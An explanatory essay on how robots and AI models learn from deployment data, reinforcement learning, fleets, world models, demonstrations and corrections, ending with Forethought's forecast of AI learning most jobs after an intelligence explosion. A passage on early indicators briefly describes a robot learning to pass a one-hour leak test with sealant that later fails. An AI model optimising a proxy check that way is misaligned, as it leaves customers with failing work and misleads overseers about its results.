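A robot that does paid work can record data without a full-time operator. Its developer can use the data to improve the next version, which may attract more customers and collect more data. Goldberg calls this loop a data flywheel and gives Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's parcel sorters as examples.

Over four years, Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million parcels, or about one parcel for every seven seconds of data. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in to help. Ambi then used what it had learned from sorting to develop a machine that stacks parcels.

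To test how much such data help, Satish and colleagues trained a model called PRIME-1 on 20 million pictures from the machines, then taught it to judge distances and choose where to grip a parcel. Its errors were 19 per cent smaller than those of Ambi's previous best model when judging distance, and 16 per cent smaller when predicting whether a grip would work. Training on public pictures instead of Ambi's own made the distance errors 23 per cent larger, which supports Levine's point about data from the real job.

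PRIME-1 used only about a tenth of the data that Ambi had collected for these tasks. The company blamed cost and a shortage of computing power, so processing data can be a bottleneck as well as collecting it. The size of the training set in hours depends on how the hours are counted. Satish and colleagues put it at 20,000 hours, while Ambi Robotics said in a press release that the same 20 million images came from more than 150,000 hours of operation.

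At Ambi's average of 5.5 years of data per year, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years. If the amount collected each year doubled annually, it would take about 14 years. To keep doubling, the company would have to find twice as many customers, or twice as much work for its machines, every year.

The loop also can't start until a robot is useful enough for somebody to buy. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots into work before learning alone is good enough. Levine told Patel in an interview that he cares more about when this loop starts than about when robots are finished, and that it could start very soon. He said robots can start sooner on narrower jobs.

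Thousands of factory robots already work around the clock, but Goldberg notes that their owners save little of the data, partly because a robot that welds the same kind of car all day records much the same data each time.

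## Learning from trial and feedback

A robot that saves recordings of its work also has to find out which attempts went well. In reinforcement learning, unlike in reading, a model must act and then receive a score before it can learn anything.

Suppose a robot tightens eight pipe joints of the same kind, and three hold while five leak. In one common method, the training program scores each joint 1 if it held and 0 if it leaked, then subtracts the average score of 0.375. The successful attempts end up with +0.625 and the failed ones with −0.375. The program adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to these numbers, so the movements in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight joints leak, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

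Each score covers a whole attempt, so if the robot cleans the pipe well but puts the washer in crooked, the low score for the leak makes it less likely to do either again. Training singles out the crooked washer as the problem only over many attempts, because the robot cleans the pipe well in both good and bad attempts but misplaces the washer mostly in bad ones.

### What a pass or a fail can teach

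In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how little information such scores carry. He measures information in bits. An outcome that had a 50 per cent chance of occurring gives one bit when it occurs, and each halving of the chance adds another.

A language model predicts each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 to 100,000. For an untrained model, learning which token came next provides up to about 16 bits of information. Later in pretraining, the model can predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits, the same as if the model had given it a one-in-eight chance. He checks this against GPT-4, which trained on about 10 trillion tokens and whose parameters he estimates can store about 30 trillion bits. That also comes to 3 bits per token, although it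 measures how much the model could store rather than how much it learned.

The result of a pass-or-fail attempt is worth at most one bit, however long the attempt takes. It is worth a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If p is the chance of success, the average information in the result is:

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the probability of success, p, is 0.5, the entropy of the outcome, H, is 1 bit. At p = 0.99, H is only 0.08 bits, because success was already likely. A robot that works 99 times out of 100 therefore gets little information from each further attempt, even though its owner may still need it to become more reliable.

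The table compares one attempt with reading the same number of tokens.

| | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading early in pretraining | up to 16,000 bits | up to 16 million bits |
| Reading late in pretraining | about 3,000 bits | about 3 million bits |
| One pass-or-fail attempt | at most 1 bit | at most 1 bit |

Ord estimates that a model writes more than 10,000 tokens in an attempt at a hard mathematics problem, and about a million in an attempt at a programming task that would take a person an hour and a half. At a million tokens per attempt, a model would have to write 3 billion tokens to get the 3,000 bits it could get from reading 1,000 tokens. Writing is also slower than reading because a model has to produce its tokens one after another, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out.

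Ord expects this to limit models' breadth more than their depth. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. By contrast, models learned thousands of subjects through pretraining that no developer had in mind.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Ord's figures are upper limits, and he acknowledges that a model may learn much less from reading. A model can also get more than one bit from an attempt if the developer gives partial credit. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that writes programs whose correctness another program can check. The model gets some credit for a program that builds but fails the check. This gives it something to learn from before it can solve the whole problem, but a rising average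 score may mean only that more of its programs build.

Written feedback could carry far more information than a numerical mark. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a mark from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written feedback could carry up to 17,600. The larger figure assumes that every token is completely unpredictable. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the feedback would carry about 3,000 bits, still roughly a thousand times as much as the mark.

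Another option is to have a stronger model grade every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* likens ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess and finding out only who won, and this method to having a teacher grade every move. It cites results from the Qwen3 developers, who used reinforcement learning to bring a small model to 67.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems in 17,920 GPU-hours. With a teacher grading each token, the model reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU-hours.

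The method needs a teacher that is already good at the task, so a robot can't learn plumbing this way until another robot is good at it. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend using plain outcome scores where a model can discover better behaviour for itself, and a teacher's detailed grading to pass that behaviour on.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers the reply that best explains why reinforcement learning works. It argues that most of what a model learns from predicting text is noise for any one task, whereas a pass or a fail is entirely about the task. Ord himself notes that much of the information in web text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. This difference in relevance would explain why models often improve a great deal within ten to a few thousand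 updates.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. The researchers took a model with 7.6 billion parameters that solved 76 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and allowed training to adjust only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91 per cent, while training the model to imitate worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, raised it to only 83 per cent. They suggest that this is because a model copying a solution has to store its incidental wording along with the method.

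Some of the 15-point gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form, since Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88 per cent for the same model without training, taken from another group's tests. The small changes also helped on harder competition problems, but those models too had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining.

That dependence on pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can do for robots. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that programs learning Atari games from scratch needed millions of hours of play for games that a person picks up in minutes. The paper argues that reinforcement learning succeeds when a model needs only a small change, and that it could not teach a model language from scratch. A robot that never gets a joint to hold scores zero on all eight attempts every time, so it first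 needs to learn from video or demonstrations until some attempts succeed.

Since Ord wrote, AI has gone much further in areas where a program can check the answer. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets computers verify every step. This kind of checking suits reinforcement learning because a program can mark any number of attempts without a person reading them. Pretraining also contributed to Claude's ability, so the proof doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. But it is consistent with Ord's view that such training can take a model past human experts in the areas it covers.

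Researchers disagree about how much computing further gains from reinforcement learning will take. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* used results from OpenAI's models to estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the improvement from letting a model use 100 times more computing on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replied that this estimate is based on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

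### When more machines stop helping

When attempts provide too little information, developers can make up for it by buying more computing power to run more of them, as long as the attempts take place inside a computer. Physical attempts also take up robots' time, and some results arrive long after the work is done.

Suppose a skill takes N attempts, each lasting a time t, and M robots share them equally. Each robot makes N/M attempts, which takes Nt/M. Suppose also that the model needs K updates that must follow one another, because each builds on the results of the one before, and that each result arrives after a feedback delay d. Those updates take at least Kd. The robots can go on practising while they wait for results, so the total time T is at least the larger of the two:

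T ≥ max(Nt/M, Kd)

A million two-minute attempts take 2 million minutes in total. Split among 1,000 machines, that is 2,000 minutes each, or about 33 hours. If each score arrives as soon as the attempt ends and the model needs 100 successive updates, Kd is only 200 minutes, so the number of machines is the limit. With 10,000 machines, the practice would also take 200 minutes, and adding more machines would save no time.

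If a robot needs 50 successive lessons about making joints that stay dry for 30 days, Kd is 1,500 days, or just over four years, whether the company owns ten robots or ten million. The company could start new joints every day and so get results every day, but those results would come from joints the robots made 30 days earlier, using only what they had learned by then.

Both cases leave out the time needed to clear up after each attempt, repair the robots and compute the updates, so real training takes longer. K is the hardest quantity to estimate. If the 50 lessons were a choice among 50 sealants, the company could test them all at once and have its answer in 30 days. The lessons have to come one after another only if nobody could know what to try next without the previous result. A larger fleet can also reduce K somewhat, because it tries more variations in each round.

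Packing boxes, sorting parcels, folding laundry and writing code that an automatic test can check are like the two-minute case. Growing crops, treating a chronic illness and running a business are closer to the 30-day case, often with longer delays. The writer Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, says of AI systems that train on month-long projects that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

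Many jobs give both fast and slow feedback. A plumber can feel within seconds that a nut has gone on crooked, see within minutes that a joint drips, and find out the following winter that the pipe needed insulation. A fleet of robots might learn to thread nuts in a weekend but still take years to learn which repairs last.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Plumbers already get an early indication of leaks by pressurizing new pipework and watching the gauge. If a one-hour pressure test could replace the 30-day wait, the 50 lessons would take about two days. Someone would first have to confirm that joints that pass the test also stay dry, which would take at least one 30-day wait. Even so, the whole project would take about a month instead of four years.

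Training on an early indicator can also reinforce the wrong behavior, because it makes whatever passes the test more likely. A robot might learn to smear on a sealant that holds for an hour but fails within a week. The company would need to keep checking some of the joints after 30 days and correct the test when it stopped predicting leaks.

Simulators shorten each attempt and the wait for feedback, but only for tasks their physics can model. They also make it easy to start again. *When Bits Hit Atoms* notes that physical systems have no reset command, so after a failed plumbing repair, for example, someone has to dry the floor and cut a new length of pipe before the next attempt.

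Some questions are mainly about durability. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives the example of touch sensors for robot hands. AI could suggest how to arrange the sensors, but simulation would be an imperfect substitute for seeing how the material holds up under a month of intense use. Similarly, according to the article, developers can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer but have to test a better robot-training method on physical robots.

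A learned world model replaces a simulator's hand-written physics, as in Zhu's project, and lets a robot compare the predicted results of many movements without making them. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If 100 real games were enough to learn the rules, the program could play the other 39,999,900 "in its head".

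Board games have exact rules that never change, so a program that has learned them can simulate any number of games without error. A corroded nut is much less predictable. If a world model has learned only from clean nuts, practising with it will repeat its mistakes about corroded ones, however long the practice continues.

### Correcting failures without repeating them

*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learned world models on physical robots. The team, led from ETH Zurich, trained three models on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects. The first chooses movements, and the second predicts how a scene will change after a movement. The third estimates how close a scene is to a finished task, so it can score a movement before the task is over.

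The robots then made about 400 attempts at simple actions by themselves over three hours, which provided data to train the two predicting models on how a robot's movements differ from a person's. For each of seven tasks, such as putting socks in a drawer or taking a drink out of a microwave, the team added 25 demonstrations by remote control. The robot then practised in two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, but never showed the robot what it should have done.

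To learn from a failure, the training program takes a moment from the failed attempt and looks for a similar moment in a successful one. It generates several alternative movements that combine what the robot would do in the failed scene with what worked in the successful one. The world model predicts the result of each movement, the progress model scores those results, and the best movement replaces the original in the training data. The robot gets a correction without having to restore the scene and try every alternative.

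Average success over the seven tasks rose from 40 to 81 per cent, or from 42 to 85 of 105 test attempts (15 per task). On the five tasks that the team tracked by round, success rose from 41 per cent to 76 per cent after the first round and 85 per cent after the second. With the same attempts and models but without the corrections, success was only 63 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also tested the predictions by putting the robot back into 30 situations in which it had failed and having it carry out proposed corrections. It recovered 19 times with the movement the models ranked highest, 10 times with one from the middle of the ranking and once with the lowest. The rankings therefore separate good corrections from bad ones, although the top-ranked correction still failed more than a third of the time.

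The method works best on near misses. The program produced usable corrections for all 14 failures in which the robot's hand was only slightly out of place, compared with 10 of 15 with larger errors. It also produced "corrections" for three of another eight failures, in which the scene had changed so much that no movement could have saved the task. These made up about 7 per cent of the corrections used for training. A longer task would give such errors more chances to accumulate, because the models would have to predict further ahead.

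### Ninety-six robots in one working day

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used more robots instead of a world model. Their study, by Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, covered five tasks. In the largest experiment, 96 two-armed robots practised packing a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box. Each attempt took about two to three minutes.

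The robots started with a model that had learned from human demonstrations and corrections. During practice, operators only reset the scene, watched for safety and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When an attempt failed, the training program took the last few seconds before the failure, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained the model more often on the robots' actions in those successful moments.

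The fleet made 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch. Success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured in 120 test attempts on two robots that had not taken part in the practice. The average over all five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 per cent. The trained robots also did better than people steering the same machines, who packed the phone correctly 75 per cent of the time. People using their own hands would presumably do much better.

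The time limit fits this experiment fairly well. The median attempt took 3.2 minutes, so 9,834 attempts shared among 96 robots should take at least five and a half hours. The robots needed just under seven hours because of resets and breakdowns. A single robot working the same hours each day would have taken 96 days.

By Ord's measure, the operators' verdicts carried at most 9,834 bits, about as much as a model gets from reading 3,300 tokens, or some 2,500 words, late in pretraining. But the model also learned from the recordings, which were typically 1.58 gigabytes each, and the program used the verdicts to choose which ones to copy. The success rate depended heavily on how the program used the verdicts. In a test with 16 robots, it reached 86.7 per cent when the program looked for moments similar to the failures. When the program copied from all successes equally, the rate was only 64.2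 per cent, lower than before the practice began.

Larger fleets generally learned more when each robot practised for the same length of time. With only eight robots, the phone-packing model got worse, possibly because there were too few successes to cover the ways it failed. The program also let each robot work at its own pace. Yu and colleagues calculated that if the program had waited for the slowest robot before every update, the fleet would have completed only 33 per cent as many attempts that day. Something broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and breakdowns took up 1.3 per cent of the robots' time.

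### Whether practice carries over to other tasks

Yu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so their results don't show whether packing phones makes a robot better at anything else. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a similar loop in which a fleet doing many tasks improves one shared model. N would grow with every new job if each needed its own practice, but later jobs would need fewer attempts if earlier practice carried over.

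Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested this in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated scenes. They had a general-purpose robot model practise on task sets of different sizes, then tested it on tasks outside those sets. As the practice tasks became more varied, the model also improved on the unfamiliar tasks, including some with kinds of object it had not practised on. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning must produce specialists.

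The method of learning made a large difference. Copying successful attempts, as the phone-packing robots did, transferred less well than training a second model, called a critic, to estimate each movement's chance of leading to success. The best results came from using the critic's estimates to retrain the robot model. Practice also helped more when the tasks required different solutions than when they were variations on one task.

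Korniak and colleagues expect such gains only when the new tasks are related to the old ones. A robot that has practised on cupboards, jars and taps might need fewer attempts to learn to fit a pipe, but it would not learn from practising on jars whether the joint will still be dry in a month.

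## Teaching a trained model with words, corrections and examples

An experienced plumber has learned over years which pipe joints stay dry. A robot could skip those years if the plumber could pass that knowledge on. Teaching a pretrained model may not require a large dataset, because the model can pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

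### What words leave out

An instruction takes the teacher a few seconds and gives the model a goal, but the model must already know what the words refer to and how to make the movements. The robotics writer Chris Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, argues that language usually underspecifies physical tasks. "Put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes, or that the owner likes the jars against one side of the fridge. It also leaves open the order of the jars, and ten different jars can stand in a row in about 3.6 million orders.

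A longer instruction could list the jars in order, but extra words do little to convey how "hand-tight" feels.

The robotics company Skild AI measured the difference in *Introducing S1*, published in August. It trained two versions of a robot model on the same data, one that took its tasks from written instructions and one that took them from a video of somebody doing the task. With 100,000 hours of training data, the robot completed 9 per cent of the steps in unfamiliar tasks when it had instructions and 66 per cent when it had a video. On familiar tasks, with only 1,000 hours of training data, instructions worked better than video, by 53 per cent to 43. Words seem to work mainly by picking out a skill the model already has.

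The robot follows an instruction for as long as the text stays in its input. A user can save the text and supply it again next time, so a verbal lesson is easy to keep, although it is not always very informative.

### What a demonstration adds

A demonstration gives the model one complete solution. Paxton's ideal demonstration is a recording of the same robot doing the same task somewhere else, which specifies every movement. He points out that people who want to fix a dryer go to YouTube rather than Wikipedia.

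Skild AI trains its model to learn from demonstrations. In pretraining, the model receives a demonstration and has to predict the actions of a robot doing the same task, often in a different scene or with a different body. No text names the task, so the model can reduce its error only by inferring what the demonstrator was trying to do. In one trial, the robot started potting a plant 11 minutes after the team began filming a person doing it.

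The version that took instructions needed about 380 remote-controlled demonstrations of a new task to match the other version's performance after one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, it did better, reaching 86 per cent.

These scores count single steps, and people corrected failures so that the robot could attempt the next step. If each step succeeded 66 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish a ten-step job unaided less than 2 per cent of the time. At 86 per cent per step, it would finish 22 per cent of the time. The true figures may be higher, because the robot often retries failed steps and Skild shows it working through unfamiliar jobs up to ten minutes long.

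A demonstration is also ambiguous, because it doesn't mark which details matter. If a plumber wipes a pipe with a blue cloth, the robot has to know that the wiping matters and the colour doesn't. Skild's robot seems fairly good at this. After a video of someone using a watering can on a plant, it used a cup of water because no can was available. When a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot did the same step without the mess. One video can't teach a robot which parts of it to ignore, so that knowledge must come from pretraining.

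Video doesn't record force either, though this may matter less than it seems. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. But those robots learned each task from the usual hundreds of demonstrations, and a single video may not be enough for a robot to work out how hard to press.

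A teacher can also give the model a picture of the finished job, which shows where everything should end up and leaves the movements to the model. Ma and colleagues used such pictures to direct the robot that succeeded in 30.5 per cent of its attempts at new tasks. Changing the picture changed what the robot did without changing its parameters. After post-training on longer tasks, the robots could still follow pictures, and could also follow ones taken from a person's viewpoint, with human hands in place of grippers. Plumbing is harder to teach this way because a tight joint and a loose one can look the same in a photograph.

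### How much the model must already know

The shortest lessons so far come from Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, also from August. A person did a task with a pair of handheld grippers, and 3 to 12 seconds of the recording went into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then succeeded in an average of 59 per cent of its attempts across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Success rose to 83 per cent with five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and ten updates to the model's parameters.

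Those ten updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15 per cent. Generalist describes such quick learning as "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", which seems right. The model had already spent more than eight months in pretraining on recordings of people working in homes, warehouses and factories. Counting only the 12 seconds would leave out most of the learning behind the skill.

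Developers disagree about where the ability comes from. Paxton writes that it doesn't seem to arise naturally in robot models, and that developers often have to train for it, as Skild did. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024), an early version, also used a training method designed to produce it. Generalist says it didn't train for the ability and was surprised when it appeared. One of its guesses is that physical work is repetitive, so a model that predicts it learns to spot and continue patterns. If Generalist is right, companies that collect more data for other reasons will also get models that learn faster.

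Engineers can also build some of the knowledge into the robot. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) splits each task into moving the hand into position and handling the object. To plug something in, for example, the hand can take any route to the socket, but the last few centimetres must be precise. The robot stores every demonstration. For a new task, it finds the demonstration whose description and object match most closely, works out how the new object is placed, moves its hand to the corresponding position and replays the recorded movement.

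A person taught this robot 1,000 everyday tasks in less than 24 hours, or under a minute and a half per task, with one demonstration of each. Earlier systems had averaged 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. In a smaller experiment, the method did better with three demonstrations per task than the alternatives did with 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues still expect a single network that learns whole movements to eventually outperform it, because the built-in structure that helps at first also limits what the robot can learn. The robot also replays a movement without watching what happens, so if a nut stuck halfway, it would go on making the movement that had turned a different nut.

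### Correcting a robot at work

A teacher who corrects a robot gives it only the difference between what it did and what it should have done. "A bit lower" is enough if everything else was right, but it doesn't help a robot that has picked up the wrong tool. The robot also needs to remember what it just did, or it can't tell what should be lower.

机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026) describes RoboICL, a method from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a few demonstrations and a running record of the robot's recent actions and what happened after each, without changing the model's parameters. The Cognitive Revolution's *Robotics Research Update, with Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind* mentions an earlier Google DeepMind project on the same problem, Learning to Learn Faster, in which robots learned more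 efficiently from people's verbal feedback.

Corrections are more easily lost than instructions or videos, which exist as files before the robot receives them. A correction makes sense only alongside the mistake that prompted it, and usually neither is kept after the session ends.

### What language models bring to a robot

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model rather than a robot model. It learned mostly from text, pictures and computer work, so its performance on a robot indicates how much general pretraining helps with physical control. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. The fifth version was very good.

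Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published in late November, reports a more systematic test. The robot is a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include carrying a box to a shelf, playing a chess move that gives checkmate, and pouring water through a coffee dripper. Each model practises a task once in each of five scenes and may write notes and code while practising. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each attempt with only a copy of its own files.

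The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking into packages. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack in total, and none of them managed to leave a single item of laundry in the washing machine. The models do well where they can calculate the position of a key or a bead in advance, but laundry changes shape as soon as the robot grips it, so they can't calculate its position the same way.

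The test leaves out real friction and contact, and ten scenes per task cover only a little of the variety in real homes. Success also depends on the state of the scene when the attempt ends, and no task has a result that takes days to appear. In the coffee task, at least 150 millilitres must have gone through the dripper, with no more than 5 per cent spilled.

Results on physical robots are lower but rising quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first AI in this test to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 attempts at the shirt. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests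 into one ranking, in which language models hold the top two places, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

How well a language model operates a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports that in the company's August 2025 test with a four-legged robot, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks by itself, and people working with its help took 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one without help in under ten minutes.

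An overly simple connection to the robot can also limit a model's performance. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose from a list of ready-made movements, and it succeeded only 25 per cent of the time on an easy test. When it watched through the cameras and directed the movements itself, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time on a harder test, at about $5 an attempt. That set-up needed adjustments because the model was slow to respond. Currently, if the robot drops a nut, it will usually hit the floor before the model can react. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Phillip Isola of MIT attributes the delay to models' thinking time and internet speeds, and suspects engineers will overcome it.

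### Whether the lesson lasts

In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models are hard to use as employees because they don't improve on the job. In his view, people are useful less for their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A model keeps the abilities it came with, and users can do little more than rewrite its instructions.

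Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. Nobody will learn to play from these notes, however good they become. He also described writing an essay with a model, whose first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them. After that, its suggestions were good and began to fit his style, but this improvement was lost when the session ended.

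Artificial Analysis' humanoid test resembles the saxophone lesson because the model starts every scored attempt with only the notes from earlier practice. Those notes were enough for the toy piano. One reason is that they can include a program that moves a finger to an exact position, which no saxophone teacher can write for a student. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already made a similar reply to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, where he was confident that, with enough work, one could write a program for a robot to play the saxophone.

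Mowshowitz thought many of Patel's other complaints had practical fixes. A user could save good examples of edited paragraphs and supply them at the start of each session. Patel had complained that a coding model would undo an improvement once it had lost the reason for it, and a comment in the code could record that reason. These fixes suit lessons that somebody can write down or collect as examples, but they help less with improvements that people make without noticing.

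The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought reinforcement learning could work much like learning on the job, where people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but Greenblatt considered both to be differences of degree that were shrinking. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expected the limitation to hold until one day somebody found a trick that removed it.

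Nobody seems to have found a single complete solution, but parts of one exist in late 2026. Models carry notes and code from one session to the next, and some fleets of robots send their experience back to improve a shared model. GEN-1.5 can learn a new task with ten small updates. But Generalist trained each task separately from the same pretrained model, and each task moved the parameters in a different direction. An employee has to retain hundreds of lessons at once without the latest one interfering with the others. *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Rich Sutton argued in August that AI's next leap would come from agents that keep learning.

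Patel's claim that users are stuck with a model's original abilities is therefore too strong now. Models can keep what somebody writes down or records, but they still mostly can't improve through practice, as a saxophone student does, until the next round of training.

### One teacher and many copies

People don't teach faster when the pupil is a machine, but what one machine learns can be copied to others. Suppose a plumber needs two hours to teach a difficult repair. Teaching it to 10,000 apprentices one at a time would take 20,000 hours, or ten working years. With 10,000 robots of the same build, the plumber teaches one and the company copies the recording or the updated parameters to the rest. That takes less than a second of the plumber's time per robot.

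At this rate, teaching even a long list of skills looks manageable. If a job requires 5,000 skills and each takes 11 minutes to demonstrate and set up, as the plant did, one teacher would need about 920 hours, less than half a working year. Twenty teachers could finish in six days. The robots would then do each step about as well as Skild's, which fails a third of the time.

More demonstrations would make them more reliable, and the number of copies determines whether that is worth the trouble. Suppose extra teaching takes h hours and raises the success rate by Δp, and each failure costs somebody c hours to put right. The teaching pays for itself after n attempts:

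n = h / (c × Δp)

Skild's other model, taught with 2,000 demonstrations, did 20 percentage points better than the one given a single video. If each demonstration takes three minutes, the teaching takes 100 hours. If each failure wastes five minutes, the improvement saves that much time after 6,000 attempts. One robot that does the step 20 times a day would need 300 days to make that many attempts, but a fleet of 1,000 would make them on the first day. A company with a large fleet should therefore teach common jobs with many demonstrations and rare ones with single videos.

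Many lessons are useful in only one place. A robot has to learn where the stopcock is in a particular house and which order the owner likes the jars in, and copying that knowledge to robots in other houses wouldn't help them. But there is usually someone in each house who can teach it. If 10,000 households each spend ten minutes showing a robot around, that takes about 1,700 hours in total, though they can all finish in the same morning. The robots need to remember what they are shown, because otherwise the households have to show them again every time.

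A slow teacher is an obstacle when few people have the knowledge and every case is different. For example, only one plumber may understand an old heating system that three previous owners altered without keeping records. That plumber has to teach the robot in person, and most of the lesson won't help in the next building.

Somebody also has to decide which lessons are general. A plumber may stop a robot from tightening a nut because the pipe is cracked. If the company copies that correction to 10,000 robots as a general rule about nuts, they will start leaving joints loose. Trying the rule on a few robots first could miss the problem for weeks, because some of the loose joints would take a month to leak.

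## How long AI would need to learn most jobs

Copying a lesson to every robot is most useful when the lesson covers a whole job. Forethought, a research organisation, has published the fullest argument that AI could learn nearly all jobs this way. In its September essay on data bottlenecks, it concludes that a shortage of data will slow automation but not stop it. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI will learn to do most of the work within a year of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems do the AI research and each improvement speeds up the next.

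### Forethought's plan

Forethought expects three phases. First, developers keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research. Then an intelligence explosion happens inside data centres, and AI learns thousands of other jobs only after that. In each phase, a developer could run short of data in quantity, coverage or quality (how well the data demonstrate a skill). A company with 1,000 hours of ordinary plumbing on film would add quantity by filming another 1,000 hours, coverage by filming its first boiler replacement, and quality by filming a master plumber.

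Forethought sees little problem with the quantity of data during the intelligence explosion, because researchers can run any number of experiments on the same data. Quality gets harder to improve once AI is better than the best people, because nobody can demonstrate how to do the work better. Coverage also gets worse, because today's models learned current AI methods from millions of posts and programs that people wrote, and there will be no similar collection for methods that AI invents.

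Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. In its example, without the bottleneck, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the bottleneck, the two steps take six months and six weeks, so progress still accelerates. The example assumes that the bottleneck slows every step by the same factor. If each new method were harder to learn than the last, the second step might take six times as long instead of one and a half times. Both steps would then take six months, and progress would no longer accelerate.

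Most of the year of delay comes from collecting data on each job in the last phase. Forethought expects that by then AI will have designed a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which Forethought counts as 300 years of experience. Four months of work by 1,000 people is about 333 person-years, or 667,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. Forethought says this could happen if the whole world worked together to do it quickly.

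### Whether AI can do AI research yet

The year begins only after the explosion. Forethought says the explosion starts when an AI company would progress as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It estimates that the two together might then supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of progress and computing power for the other half, software would improve about three times faster, because the square root of ten is 3.2.

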